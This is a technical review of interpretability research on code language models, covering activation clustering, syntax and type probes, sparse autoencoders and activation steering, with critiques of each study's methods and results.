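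Spelling can't explain why a cluster contains both `abs` and `floor`, but in Java both usually follow `Math.`, so the cluster may just contain words that occur after `Math.`. Clusters that separate identical tokens provide better evidence. If the `<` in `i < n` and the `<` in `List<String>` fall into different clusters, the difference must come from the surrounding code.

CoCoA clusters only leaves, so larger constructs such as loops don't appear as units. *What, Where, and How* (2026) clusters syntax concepts instead of tokens, using newer Qwen and DeepSeek code models. Python's control-flow constructs form groups in layer 14 of the Qwen model.

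### Naming the clusters with a language model

CoCoA uses a language model to name the groups because syntax labels can't describe a group like the mathematical functions. The final prompt shows each token in its full line of code, with instructions to produce a short label, three to five semantic tags and a description. The paper names GPT-4o as the labelling model in its description of the method, but Gemini 2.0 Flash in its experimental settings.

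CoCoA checked the machine's labels against the undergraduates' labels. In this evaluation, 95.8% of the machine's labels were judged acceptable, and 83.2% of its semantic tags and 38.4% of its syntactic labels were rated better than the human ones. The other 61.6% of the syntactic labels were not necessarily worse, because "same" was also a possible rating.

According to the appendix, these ratings come from a single expert who knew the taxonomy. On the questionnaire, the expert judged whether GPT-4o's label was better than the human label, so they apparently knew which was which. The ratings also measure whether a label sounds right for the tokens shown. A stricter test would show someone only the label and ask them to pick out the cluster's remaining tokens from a mixed list. A label such as "Variable Usage" might be rated acceptable and still be nearly useless for picking out those tokens.

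*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) avoids some of these problems by prompting the labelling model to give specific labels rather than vague ones such as "abbreviations". The prompt also includes only the text before each token, along with the tokens that the code model predicts next. Leaving out the later text matters for models that process code from left to right, such as DeepSeek-Coder. If the labelling model is given the whole line `count = count + 1`, it may label the first `count` a "counter being incremented", although the code model had not yet processed the `+ 1` when it computed that activation.

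### Do the clusters survive changes to the code?

If clusters reflect what code does, they should remain similar when someone rewrites the code without changing its behaviour. CoCoA measures this by clustering the activations before and after an edit. It pairs each old cluster with a new one so that the total overlap is as large as possible, then calculates the Cluster Sensitivity Index (CSI):

CSI = 1 − average of |C ∩ C′| / |C ∪ C′|

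C and C′ are the two clusters in a pair. A CSI of 0 means that the clusters are identical.

| Edit | CSI |
|---|---|
| Replacing names with canonical ones | 0.000 |
| Negating Boolean expressions | 0.232 |
| Turning `switch` statements into conditions | 0.301 |
| Renaming identifiers | 0.325 |
| Inserting statements that do nothing | 0.416 |
| Reordering statements | 0.469 |

For two clusters of equal size, a CSI of 0.325 means that about 19% of the tokens have left the cluster. For reordered statements, about 31% have left. Inserted statements raise the CSI even if no existing token moves. For example, adding 20 new tokens to a cluster of 100 gives a CSI of 0.17.

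The CoCoA paper describes the clusters as robust and reports an average CSI of 0.288. That average covers 11 code edits and three fine-tuned models. The edits alone average 0.312.

Two of those fine-tuned models have a CSI of exactly 0, which would mean that no token changed clusters. This is hard to reconcile with the changes in alignment, because fine-tuning on language identification cut the share of clusters with a common prefix from 33% to 12%. The calculation may have compared these clusters with themselves.

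The results also don't include the CSI between two K-means runs on the same unedited code. K-means can produce different clusters from the same data if it starts from different centres, so without this comparison a reader can't tell whether 0.325 reflects the new names or mostly the instability of the algorithm.

### From an influential token to a cluster

CoCoA also uses the clusters to explain individual predictions. The method comes from *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), which developed it for English text. CoCoA's main test uses a version of CodeBERT that identifies the programming language of a piece of code.

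First, Integrated Gradients gives each input token a share of the prediction. CoCoA then keeps the highest-scoring tokens until their shares add up to at least half of the total. If the top three tokens in a PHP file had shares of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, it would keep all three, because the first two add up to only 0.45. The shares depend on settings such as the neutral baseline. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), which reimplements the method for English, uses a baseline of zeros and approximates the integral in 500 steps.

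Next, a logistic regression classifier assigns each of these tokens to a cluster on the basis of its activation z:

P(cluster i | z) = exp(wᵢ · z + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · z + bⱼ)

The classifier learns the weights wᵢ and bᵢ from tokens whose clusters are already known. Finally, a language model receives the token, its line of code and the words in the chosen cluster, and explains how they relate.

Suppose Integrated Gradients highlights a `<`. If the chosen cluster also contains `>`, `==` and `!=`, the token is probably a comparison. If the cluster contains type names and other brackets around types, the token is probably a type delimiter, as in `List<String>`. If the cluster contains the opening tags of PHP code, the `<` belongs to `<?`. That tag explains the prediction "PHP" well because it is specific to PHP, while a comparison explains much less because almost every language writes comparisons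 this way.

The PHP case is weaker evidence that the model's activations encode the token's role. The model learned to identify languages, so its activations for all PHP tokens may differ from those for Java tokens. That difference alone could put the two kinds of `<` into separate clusters. Comparing two uses of `<` within Java would be a better test.

The classifier must also choose one of the existing clusters, even when none fits. CoCoA could instead measure the distance to the nearest cluster centre and report "no match" above a set limit. The written explanations have a similar weakness, because the prompt gives the language model the code's programming language and asks whether the cluster helps to predict it, which invites a plausible justification after the fact. CoCoA's three annotators saw these explanations alongside the clusters when they judged whether the clusters helped to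 explain predictions.

CoCoA also tried the method on detecting compilation errors, the more relevant task for debugging, but found the attributions unstable. It reports evaluation results only for language identification.

### What the filter and K-means leave out

CoCoA removes tokens that occur more than 15,000 times and discards clusters with more than 15,000 members. The token filter removes `{` and `;`, which each have their own label in Tree-sitter. If those labels are among the 72, full coverage is impossible.

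The filter also causes a problem for explanations. CoCoA acknowledges that attribution methods often highlight punctuation. If the classifier never saw a semicolon during training, it will still assign semicolons to a cluster of other tokens.

For English text, *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps 20 randomly chosen occurrences of each word. Applied to code, this rule would keep `;` in the data without letting it outnumber everything else, although 20 occurrences might be too few for a symbol with many uses.

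The CoCoA team first tried to choose the number of clusters with the elbow method, which looks for the point after which adding clusters improves the fit only slightly. The method gave no clear answer, so they chose the number by hand. Dalvi and colleagues had the same difficulty with BERT. Too few clusters would merge different uses of a token, and too many would split a single use into arbitrary pieces.

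K-means assumes that clusters are nearly spherical and similar in size (*To Word Senses and Beyond*, 2024). Word frequencies in real language are very uneven, with a few common words and many rare ones. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) tested the effect of this mismatch on speech in three languages and found that methods that build clusters from the bottom up recovered the words consistently better than K-means. Frequencies in code are uneven too, so K-means may split a common concept into several clusters and merge rare ones.

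The evidence from text models is more favourable to K-means. Hawasly and colleagues used both methods to cluster the same 245,000 tokens from a BERT model fine-tuned on parts of speech, and 60% of the K-means clusters matched a label, compared with 48% of the hierarchical ones. Coverage was 60% for both. K-means also needs far less memory. In Yu and colleagues' tests, hierarchical clustering used 229 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets, while K-means handled 500,000 tokens with 17.5 gigabytes.

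CoCoA used hierarchical clustering only on smaller subsets of its data. A later student project for the Iowa State University laboratory that produced CoCoA put K-means, hierarchical clustering and three other algorithms into one software library, which should make it easier to compare the algorithms directly on code.

### Does the model use what the clusters show?

Even a perfect cluster of comparison operators would show only that their activations are close together. The model might use this similarity to predict what comes next, or the similarity might be a by-product of the contexts in which these operators occur. CoCoA includes no experiment that distinguishes these possibilities. Its link to Integrated Gradients doesn't distinguish them either, because that method shows that a token influenced the prediction but not whether the features it shares with its cluster did.

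Yu and colleagues tested this more directly for text. They averaged the activations in a cluster to get a direction v, then removed that direction from the activation h that determines the model's answer:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

If the model relies on what the cluster represents, its confidence should change. For K-means clusters, the average change across three classification tasks was largest in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that was fine-tuned for classification, where it ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. It was smaller in the two models that generate text, ranging from 0.06 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.01 to 0.05 in Llama 2.

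Removing a cluster's whole average may greatly change the model's output for reasons unrelated to the concept, because the average also contains features that nearly all activations share. For code, a researcher could first subtract the overall average from the average of a "comparison" cluster, then remove the resulting direction at a `<` and check whether the next tokens change more than they do after removing an unrelated cluster's direction.

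## Can syntax trees, types and scope be read from a model's activations?

Unlike clustering, a probe can find information that barely affects the distances between activations, because a researcher trains it on the right answers.

To train a probe for node types, a researcher runs many programs through a model and saves the activation of every token at one layer. A parser supplies the labels, such as `identifier` or `comparison_operator`. The simplest probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the model's unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on new programs and repeats the procedure at other layers.

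High accuracy means a simple formula can recover the label from the activation. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be at another layer or in a form this probe can't read.

### Rebuilding the syntax tree

Early probes for code predicted single properties, such as a program's length or cyclomatic complexity. In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) tried to recover the whole syntax tree, including the non-terminal nodes, which have no tokens of their own.

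Their method first turns the tree into numbers. Suppose a block contains the statements `count = 0` and `return count`. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, the method records how high in the tree their branches meet, after adding helper nodes so that every branch splits in two:

| Neighbours | `count`, `=` | `=`, `0` | `0`, `return` | `return`, `count` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

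Splitting the text at the largest number separates the two statements, and splitting each part in the same way rebuilds the rest. Only the order of the heights matters. The probe therefore learns a matrix B that projects each activation h into a smaller space, where the squared distance between neighbours should follow the same order:

d̂ᵢ = ‖B hᵢ₋₁ − B hᵢ‖²

The direction of the difference between the two projected activations gives the label of the node that joins them. Hernández López and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 code samples per language. In the results below, a node counts as correct only if its label, first token and last token are all right. The F1 score combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of real nodes that the probe found:

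| Source of the activations | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's embeddings alone | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CodeBERT's embeddings with random, untrained layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa, trained on English text | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT, also trained on data flow | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The gap between the first two rows and the rest shows that the probe can't build a tree from just any activations. But RoBERTa comes close to the code models, although its training data consisted of books and Wikipedia. The probe may therefore be using fairly general information about neighbouring words and punctuation, and learning from its 20,000 examples how to translate it into Python's node types. The scores are weak evidence that the models themselves represent Python's grammar.

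The best results came from the middle layers and from projections with 64 to 128 dimensions, out of 768. Hernández López and colleagues conclude that the models store syntax compactly. But the best number of dimensions depends partly on the design of the probe. The researchers force the rows of B to be perpendicular and of equal length, so B can drop directions but can't shrink them. At the full 768 dimensions, B would only rotate the activations, and everything unrelated to syntax would still affect the distances. A probe that could shrink the directions unrelated to syntax might not get worse as its dimensions increase.

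Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, trained a related probe to predict the number of edges between any two tokens in the tree. For Python, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances was 0.85 at CodeBERT's fifth layer and 0.86 at GraphCodeBERT's. The embeddings alone reached 0.60, so much of the result doesn't require the model to process the context.

They also built trees without training a probe, by splitting the code wherever the attention patterns or activations of two neighbouring tokens differed most. The resulting trees had an F1 score of 45 out of 100 for CodeBERT and 51 for GraphCodeBERT, compared with 17 for random trees and 26 for trees that always branch to the right. This is useful evidence because there was no trained probe that could have learned the task itself. The right-branching trees recovered 44% of parameter lists, compared with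 CodeBERT's 41%, but only 8% of assignments, compared with CodeBERT's 70%.

### What could the probe learn by itself?

A probe for node types can score well by memorising that `return` belongs to a `return_statement`. This requires only the word's identity, which almost any activation contains. A powerful probe could also combine scattered clues into an answer that the model never computes.

One reply is to also train a probe on a control task, which gives each word a fixed random label, so the probe can learn it only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

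*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) retrains its probes on randomly permuted labels. If the same word gets different labels in different places, a probe can't memorise a label for each word and should perform at chance on new programs. This control can reveal a faulty experiment, such as test data leaking into the training data, but it doesn't show how well the probe would perform using word identity alone.

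A second reply is to compare the probe with a simple baseline. Hernández López and colleagues used both embeddings and untrained layers as baselines, while Wan and colleagues used embeddings. Other baselines make predictions from a fact about the input. For instance, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) compares a correctness probe with a prediction from prompt length alone. The probe scores 0.842 and the prompt-length baseline scores 0.657, where guessing would score 0.5.

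Researchers can also remove surface cues or make them misleading. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which probes for English grammar failed to generalise to sentences made of nonsense words. The equivalent for code is to rename identifiers. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) explains that renaming a suitable variable and all references to it leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. After renaming, a probe should give the same answers if it reads types or roles from the activations, but fail if it relies on names such as `string`. The 2022 work on tree probes didn't include this test.

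### Keywords and identifiers

*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) challenges the early results. It concludes that models represent relations among keywords and punctuation, and among identifiers, but not between the two groups. Such a model might fail to connect the `if` in `countCharts` with the names in its condition.

Wan and colleagues counted only attention weights above 0.3. In one CodeBERT attention head (a component with its own set of attention weights), 67% of the links above this threshold joined tokens with the same parent in the syntax tree. Anand and colleagues point out that the threshold discards more than 99.5% of the weights, so the remaining links cover few of the tree's relations. They also found that the heads with the highest percentages often just link each token to the next one. This objection may not apply to the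 67% figure, because Wan and colleagues say they excluded adjacent tokens.

With a threshold of 0.05, Anand and colleagues found 30 to 40% of syntactic relations and around half of the data-flow relations in the best single head of each layer. CodeBERT has 12 heads per layer, and different heads could cover different relations, so these figures don't show that the model as a whole misses most of them.

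Anand and colleagues analyzed activations with DirectProbe, which groups the training examples into clusters that each contain a single label, then gives each test example the label of the nearest cluster. This doesn't require training a classifier. One task was to predict the distance in the syntax tree between a keyword and another token. The distance from `if` to a name is 2 in `if found:` but 3 in `if letter == character:`, because the comparison adds a node.

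The choice of tokens changes what this task measures. When the second token can be anything, many pairs are easy. For example, `def` and the colon that ends the same line are always siblings, so recognising the two tokens is often enough to identify them as siblings. An identifier's name gives no such clue, so pairs of a keyword and an identifier are a better test of syntax.

The results on that test vary more between models than the conclusion suggests. Averaged over the five distances, GraphCodeBERT's accuracy drops from 0.71 when the second token can be of any kind to 0.61 when it must be an identifier. CodeT5's accuracy drops by the same amount, and CodeRL's by 0.07. For the other five models in the main comparison, the two averages differ by less than 0.05, and two of these models do better with identifiers. Even the lowest average, 0.51, is well above the 0.2 expected from guessing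 among five equally common labels. The models seem to represent these relations imperfectly rather than not at all.

The choice of probe also matters. DirectProbe uses distances in the full activation space, which can depend more on a word's identity than on its syntactic role. A trained projection can ignore most of that space, and AST-Probe worked best when its projection did so. The main DirectProbe results also come from the last layer, while both tree probes worked best in the middle layers.

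Anand and colleagues argue that linear probes are unsuitable because DirectProbe usually needed more clusters than there were labels. In their results for keywords and identifiers, however, four of the eight models needed exactly five clusters for the five distance labels. Extra clusters also wouldn't contradict the earlier probes. Wan and colleagues read tree distance from the length of a projected difference, and differences of equal length can point in many directions, so they need not form one cluster.

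### Token roles and control flow

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, also doubted that distances between activations reflect syntax. In one of their examples, CodeBERT's activation for a variable `a` in a condition was closer to the activation for an `a` in another statement than to the one for `b` in the same condition. This is a good argument against using raw distances, but a trained projection can correct for the problem.

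Their own probes predict whether two pieces of code belong to the same small subtree and what role each token plays. The role labels, 36 for Java and 33 for C and C++, are more specific than a parser's. For example, a bracket gets one label around a condition and another around the arguments of a call, so the probe can't label brackets correctly by recognising the character alone.

Information about pairs was easiest to read in early layers. For the four smaller models, the best results came from layers 2 to 4 of 12, with scores above 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Information about individual roles was easier to read in deeper layers. Whether syntax is easiest to read in the middle layers therefore depends on which part of syntax the probe predicts.

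Ma and colleagues then tested three relations between statements in a program:

- **Control flow:** one statement can run directly after the other.
- **Control dependency:** one statement decides whether the other runs, as an `if` condition does for its body.
- **Data dependency:** one statement uses a value that the other produces.

Control dependency was the easiest to read and control flow the hardest. This may seem odd, since many control-flow links join consecutive lines. Ma and colleagues connect the ranking to models' difficulty with predicting how code runs. Such a ranking also depends on the examples. If most unrelated pairs are far apart in the text in one task and close together in another, the first task will be easier for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.

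These probes are also more powerful than linear ones because they combine the tokens of each piece of code with trainable attention and pass the result through a small neural network. Ma and colleagues report results for the embedding layer but include no control task with random labels, so it is hard to tell how much the probe learned on its own. StarCoder and CodeLlama, the largest models in the study, had no clear advantage over the smaller ones. The relations were therefore no easier to extract from larger models with these probes, but this doesn't show that the larger models understand code less well.

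### Types that are written down and types that are not

North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025), in *Beyond Syntax*, traced how type information reaches a variable. They generated short programs in Python, Java and Go and searched Llama 2, GPT-J and Pythia for attention heads in which a variable's name always gives its highest attention weight to the word for its type. Each model had heads that did this in all three languages, even though the languages put the type in different places.

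A probe trained on the output of these heads identified the types perfectly. North and colleagues then trained probes on the full activations after these heads. Probes trained on one language reached accuracies from 0.72 to 1.00 on the other two. This supports their conclusion that the models represent types similarly across languages.

To test whether the heads supply this information, they set the heads' output to zero and applied the same probes again. Before this change, every probe had an accuracy of 1.00 on its own language. Afterwards, the accuracies were:

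| Model | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The heads clearly matter for Python, but most of the information about Java types reaches the variable by another route. The drops in accuracy may overstate the role of the heads. Removing them produces activations unlike those the probes were trained on, which could lower accuracy even if the type were still present. Removing an equal number of other heads would show how large this effect is. The test also measures only the probes' accuracy, not the effect on the code the model writes.

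In these programs, the type is a word in the text, so the heads only have to copy it. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, tested a harder case. They generated 90,000 programs each in Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. Each program defines two functions that accept different types, then calls one of them with part of its name missing:

```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

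def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)

n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

Here `n` is an integer, so the missing letter must be `a`. Linear probes use the activation at the gap to predict the type of the argument `n` or of the result `y`. The eight possible types are strings, Booleans, integers, decimal numbers and lists of each. The scores below are selectivity in percentage points, for probes trained and tested on the same kind of program. The second number in each cell comes from programs with misleading names, such as an integer called `var_str`.

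| Type to predict | Programs | CodeLlama 7B | SantaCoder 1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Java | 87 → 74 | 87 → 71 |
| Argument | Python with annotations | 86 → 64 | 86 → 70 |
| Argument | Python without annotations | 84 → 61 | 85 → 76 |
| Result | Java | 91 → 80 | 83 → 72 |
| Result | Python with annotations | 83 → 69 | 79 → 68 |
| Result | Python without annotations | 44 → 32 | 40 → 32 |

The control used random labels for each token rather than for each word, and its accuracy stayed close to chance. Selectivity is therefore little more than accuracy minus chance here. With eight types, a perfect probe would have a selectivity of about 87.5 if the control were at chance. The random names in the programs and the misleading names in the second test are stronger controls.

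The last row is the most informative. In Java and annotated Python, the type of `y` is written just before the call, so a probe can succeed if the model has copied it. Without annotations, the type has to be inferred from what the function returns, and the score falls by about half. A probe trained on Java also transfers poorly to this task, scoring 4 for CodeLlama and 15 for SantaCoder. The same transfer scores 73 and 64 for the argument's type, probably because a value such as `30328` reveals its type in any language.

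Misleading names lower every score in the table, but all the scores stay well above zero, so the models use other evidence about types as well as names. The weak result on unannotated Python is a serious limitation for finding errors, because that code has no written types for a programmer to check.

Gorgone and Carcassi also found that their first setup had split CodeLlama's marker for the gap into four tokens. Treating it as one token improved the probe's accuracy, so a low probe score can come from the tokenizer, just as a low token probability can.

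### Scope and binding

There is much less evidence that scope can be read from activations. North and colleagues mention function scope in their abstract, but their results cover only variable types, and they leave scope to future work.

The data-flow task of Anand and colleagues comes closer. DirectProbe classified pairs of identifiers by whether the value of one comes from the other, is computed from it, or has no link to it. For GraphCodeBERT, accuracy was 0.94 and 0.93 for the two kinds of link but 0.71 for unlinked pairs. For CodeT5, it was 0.86 and 0.90 for the links but 0.57 for unlinked pairs. This pattern could arise if the activations mostly encode whether two identifiers have the same name. Separate variables in different functions can share a name, and only the rules of scope distinguish them from repeated uses of one variable.

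*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) uses a task that makes such shortcuts harder. Each program sets variables to digits or to other variables, and the model has to find one variable's final value by following a chain of up to four assignments. Other chains branch off or run alongside it as distractions. The task tests binding, the link between a name and its value, but it doesn't test scope, because the programs have no functions or blocks and every name is valid everywhere.

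A direct test of scope could use two programs that differ only in the line `global count`. The probe would have to predict whether `count` inside the function refers to the same variable as `count` outside it. Both programs would use the same names, so this could not be predicted from the names alone. Vasson and colleagues have used probes to study the role a variable plays, another property that a name's syntax label doesn't indicate.

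### A model without attention

*Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) extends DirectProbe to state space models, which have no attention. In CodeSSM, the model they studied, each layer combines tokens using two filters, one for each direction, that weight other tokens by distance. Wu and colleagues compared CodeSSM with RoCoder, a transformer of similar size trained on the same amount of data. Most comparisons between published models aren't matched this way, so the differences they find could come from the training data.

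After general training, CodeSSM's activations gave better results than RoCoder's on syntax and, in deeper layers, on data flow. The ranking reversed when both models learned to infer types. CodeSSM lost information about tokens that are close together in the syntax tree, while RoCoder gained it. RoCoder is also better at inferring types.

Wu and colleagues examined CodeSSM's filters to find the cause. During this training, the filters in the early layers shifted towards nearby tokens, apparently at the expense of distant ones, yet the model still became worse at short-range syntax. The researchers suggest that two filters per layer are too few to handle both ranges. Changes to the architecture based on this analysis raised type-inference scores by up to 2 points and code-search scores by up to 6. The improvement makes their explanation more credible, although the changes may also have helped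 for other reasons.

### When can the model use the information?

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe can read from an activation with what the model's own remaining layers can output from it. They gave models short Python programs that use loops, conditions or function calls and produce a single digit. At every layer, they used a linear probe to predict the correct digit from the last token's activation.

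They then copied the same activation into a second prompt, which contained the question but not the program, and let the model's remaining layers answer it. If the answer was right, the activation already held the digit in a form those layers could use.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the probe succeeded on average 10.7 layers before the model's own layers did. Across 16 models, the gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the layers. Some of this gap could be due to luck, because a probe that guesses at every layer will sometimes be right early. Chen and colleagues checked for this by requiring correct answers at two or three consecutive layers, and their main findings remained stable.

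The gap helps explain why some programs are harder than others. With one function call, the model reached a usable answer and kept it in 61.1% of cases, but with three nested calls this fell to 2.5%. The probe could still read the correct digit at about the same depth. With longer calculations, the model more often reached a usable answer and then lost it in later layers. Putting the earlier activation back at a later layer restored the correct answer in 47.8% of such cases, averaged across program types.

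The second prompt is a demanding test because it removes the code that later layers could normally use. An activation that fails this test may still be enough when the code is available, so the true gap could be smaller.

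## Does changing an internal feature change the syntax the model writes?

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they find. To test that, researchers change the model's activations or weights and compare the code it writes with and without the change. For example, if the model relies on the information that `total` accumulates a sum, removing that information should make it write code that no longer accumulates anything. The code should stay the same if the information is only a by-product.

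Whether or not the code changes when a feature is changed, the result is not conclusive by itself. If the code changes, the cause may be serious damage to the model, which can also remove an accumulating variable by turning the whole program into nonsense. Researchers therefore need to compare the feature change with random changes of the same kind and check that the code still works. If the code stays the same, another part of the network may have supplied the missing information.

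### Sparse autoencoders

The researcher first has to choose what to change. A single neuron is often a poor choice because it may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to separate such mixtures. It rewrites an activation h as a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

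ĥ = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE learns the weights W_enc, b_enc and b_dec, along with a direction dᵢ for each feature, which is what that feature contributes to the activation. In the basic version, training makes this sum as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Some newer SAEs limit the number of active features in other ways. One public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose activations have 2,304 numbers, has about 16,000 features.

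Nothing in SAE training refers to syntax, so someone has to name the features afterwards, as with clusters. An SAE also loses any part of the activation h that is missing from its reconstruction ĥ. *What, Where, and How* points out that each SAE is specific to one model, so the features of two models don't automatically correspond.

### Adding a direction and removing one

Steering means adding a direction to the activation while the model generates text:

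h′ = h + α d

The number α sets the strength. The direction d can come from an SAE feature, a probe's weights, or the average difference between activations in two sets of examples.

Removal can work on the model's weights instead. Many parts of the network write to the activation through a weight matrix W, each row of which is a vector that the part can add. With d̂ as the direction scaled to length 1 and written as a row, the new matrix is:

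W′ = W − (W d̂ᵀ) d̂

This subtracts each row's component along d̂, so these parts can no longer write in that direction. For example, if h = (3, 4) and d̂ = (1, 0), adding the direction with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and removing it gives (0, 4). Removing the direction from the weights affects every token, including those in the prompt, while steering can be limited to generated tokens.

### What probes and features reveal about variable roles

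Vasson and colleagues used both methods to study the eleven variable roles, such as stepper and gatherer. They automatically labelled variables in 126,926 files, but 74% of these variables are fixed values and only 724 are followers.

For the main test, the researchers matched 4,238 variables that have a role with similar variables that lack it. They used five models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B), each with its own SAEs at four layers. The activation for `total` in `total += price` doesn't yet reflect the `+= price` that follows, so they inserted another mention of the variable after the statement, such as `print(total)`, and read the activation there.

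Probes on the full activations had an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.72 for the best single SAE features. Average precision measures how well a method ranks variables with the role above those without it, and giving every variable the same score would give 0.50. The probes did only slightly worse after the researchers replaced the variables' names with neutral ones.

A harder test used 1,698 edits that remove a variable's role while leaving most of the program intact. One edit changes a fixed increment, `step`, to `step + abs(dy)`, where `dy` varies with the data, so the variable being incremented changes from a stepper to a gatherer. Language models reviewed the edits. The table shows how often each method ranked the original above its edited version, next to its result on the matched variables. Guessing would score 0.5 in both columns.

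| Method | Matched variables (AUROC) | Original against edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activation | 0.91 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| Probe on 64 SAE features | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.75 |
| Best single feature | 0.72 to 0.78 | 0.62 to 0.71 |

A simple classifier given only short runs of characters from the code scored 0.750 on the edited pairs, better than any model's single features and about as good as the 64 features together. The SAEs therefore lose much of what makes the full activations more informative than the text.

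The probes' yes-or-no decisions were also much worse than their rankings. They scored the original variable above the edited one in 81 to 88% of pairs, but still labelled 68 to 71% of the edited variables as having the role. This can happen if, for example, an edit lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5. A programmer with only one version of the code would get the wrong label and have no second score for comparison.

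Individual features tend to represent something broader than a role. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, describes the best feature for most-wanted holders in one layer of Gemma 3 4B as "highest or lowest extremes". The feature responds to code that searches for a minimum and to an English sentence about finding the lowest fares. The corresponding feature for one-way flags responds to Booleans in general. It scores 0.949 at separating matched variables but only 0.354 on edited code, which is worse than guessing. An edit can stop a variable from being a one-way flag without changing the number of Booleans in the program.

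### Steering variable roles

Vasson and colleagues then tested whether such features affect the code that the three Gemma models write. They used 121 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each, and chose features for five of the roles. For each feature, they repeated the experiment with ten random features from the same layer.

An ideal result for `countCharts` would be that removing the walker feature makes the model write `return string.count(character)`. The function would still work, but without a variable that moves through the string. The researchers looked for outcomes like this in tasks where both the reference solution and the model's usual answer contained the role:

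| Model | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and code passed | Usual answer had also passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 | 13 |

The roles often disappeared, but usually the program no longer worked or had never worked. The share in the third column was 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points higher for the chosen features than for random ones, but all three confidence intervals include zero. For most-wanted holders in Gemma 2 2B, removing the chosen feature eliminated the role every time, but so did removing at least one of the random features.

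The models' weakness accounts for some of the failures. Without any intervention, they solved only 33, 14 and 67 of the 121 tasks. Sometimes they kept writing after finishing the function, adding a heading for a Java solution and more code. Because the tests ran the whole output, correct functions could fail for reasons unrelated to variable roles. The random features were tested under the same conditions, so this doesn't explain why the chosen ones had no clear advantage, but it leaves few working programs in which an advantage could appear.

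Adding a feature's direction was less effective at changing roles. When Gemma 2 2B's usual answer lacked a role that the reference solution had, adding the direction introduced that role in at most 19% of cases. It had more effect on calls to `range`: adding a stepper feature raised the share of programs that call it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 9 points in Gemma 3 4B. These figures compare steered programs with the model's usual ones, not with randomly steered ones, and cover only pairs in which both programs could be parsed.

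Steering turned a failing answer into a passing one in 8 of 292 attempts with the two smaller models, across six different problems. In one case, the model replaced a bare `return 0` with a working search for the most common item. But two of the repaired programs still didn't contain the role the researchers were trying to add, so the role can't explain why they worked.

The researchers also tried to use a set of practice tasks to choose a strength that wouldn't harm correctness. They tested directions from probes and SAEs on four roles in three models. In ten of the eleven combinations they could complete, the best strength was zero. In the eleventh, each direction added the role to one working program out of five, and so did a random direction.

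### Steering type predictions

Steering has worked much better for types. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) started with Python and TypeScript programs in which a model correctly predicted a missing type annotation. They then made changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as renaming variables and types or deleting other annotations, until the model got it wrong. In one program, renaming the parameter `config` to `__tmp0` made a model predict `Repository` instead of `dict`.

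They calculated the steering direction from hundreds of such pairs:

v = average of (activation for the original program − activation for the edited program)

The activations come from the last token before the missing type. Adding v there, at five neighbouring layers, repaired 50 to 60% of the wrong TypeScript predictions when the programs contained all kinds of edits, and up to 80% when the only edits were renamed types. The tests used 100 tasks per set and five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Adding random directions instead of v did much worse, as did putting two worked examples in the prompt.

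An earlier version of the paper, by Lucchetti and Guha (2024), had larger test sets and gives exact figures for two StarCoderBase models. These are the shares of wrong Python predictions that steering corrected:

| Edit | 1B model, steering | 1B model, random direction | 7B model, steering | 7B model, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Removed annotations | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
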